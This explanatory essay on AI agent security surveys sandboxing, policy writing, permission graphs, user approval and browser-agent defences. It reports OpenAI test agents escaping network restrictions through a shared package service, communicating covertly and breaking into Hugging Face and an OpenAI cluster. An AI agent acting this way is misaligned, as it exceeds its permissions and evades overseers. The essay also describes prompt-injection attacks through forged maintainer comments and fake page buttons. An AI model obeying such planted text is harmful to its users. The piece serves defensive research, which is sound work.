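A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses a piece of code can reach. It carries over almost unchanged, because the restriction is the same whether a person or a model wrote the code. But a sandbox can't protect data the agent needs for its work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an agent with sandboxed code could still reveal private database records in the analysis or chart it produces for the user.

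A sandbox also has to cover indirect routes. In 2026, OpenAI was testing agents in separate sandboxes with some of the models' safeguards off. The agents, which nobody outside OpenAI was directing, could reach a shared service for downloading software packages. They used it to exchange messages and get around the network restrictions, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

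*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains this as a failure to apply the old principles. The package service could make outside requests for the agents, so it was a confused deputy, and its shared storage let supposedly isolated agents communicate. The explanation is convincing, and a hostile program could have used the same gaps. But most conventional programs don't search for ways out of their sandbox. If capable agents do this without an attacker's help, a gap that might once have gone unnoticed for years becomes much more dangerous.

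### Who writes the policy?

Most of these remedies work only if someone writes good rules. *Bounded Agents* reports that each of AgentDojo's simulated environments needed its own settings for classifying actions, interpreting the user's intent and restricting combinations of actions. The shop could write such settings for four functions, but a company whose employees connect new MCP servers every week would struggle to keep up. Choi and colleagues also consider detailed policies laborious to maintain, and know of no practical way to generate them automatically with high accuracy.

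Reviewing each permission separately can also miss dangerous combinations. Suppose one of the shop's agents reads tickets and writes notes but can't send money, while another reads those notes and issues refunds. Both agents might pass a least-privilege review, yet an attacker could use a ticket to influence the first agent's notes and, through them, the second agent's refunds.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes drawing a graph of such connections. The graph links one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads or the two can communicate directly, provided the potential damage exceeds a threshold the company chooses. An agent's effective power then includes the permissions of every agent it can reach. The graph would help the shop notice the refund problem, although a link doesn't prove that an attacker could use it. Researchers in conventional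 access control have long studied how permissions combine, so the problem predates AI agents.

### Asking the user

When no rule covers an action, the agent can ask its user to approve it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Reviewing an email is much harder through a voice assistant than on a computer. Even a careful reader can miss secrets that an attacker has encoded in invisible characters.

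A person may also see the same false information that misled the model. Choi and colleagues tested an attack on three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They wrote a comment on a public software project, and inside it they forged a second comment that appeared to come from one of the project's maintainers and recommended a command as a fix. All three agents asked for approval before running the command, but their explanations presented it as the maintainer's advice, so the user had a plausible reason to agree.

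A better approval request would show facts supplied by ordinary code, such as the real author of the comment and the exact command. Users would also pay more attention if they received fewer requests. *Bounded Agents* tests one setting that rejects every action needing approval and another that simulates a person's consent, but neither measures how well a real person would judge a request after dozens of others that day.

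### Agents that work through a screen

Some agents operate a web browser by clicking and typing, which makes a useful policy harder to write. A call to `send_email` has a recipient that code can check, but a click at a given position could open a menu or delete an account.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the requests that the browser sends to a website. Deleting an account eventually produces a request to delete it, whatever clicks the agent uses. The system can therefore apply a rule such as allowing only comments on issue 745.

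This could limit another attack that Choi and colleagues tested. Some browser agents give the model a numbered list of the buttons on a page. An attacker can write a product review that looks like an extra button with an existing number, so that the model chooses one button and the browser clicks another. The six models tested accepted the forged button in 33% to 100% of cases. Replacing the numbers with unpredictable labels reduced this to zero when the attacker didn't guess a label. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser already uses such labels.

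ceLLMate could block the resulting request even if the agent clicked the wrong button, provided that its policy didn't allow that request. But it relies on website developers to explain what their sites' requests mean, and researchers are still looking for a reliable way to turn a user's plain-language task into rules about those requests.
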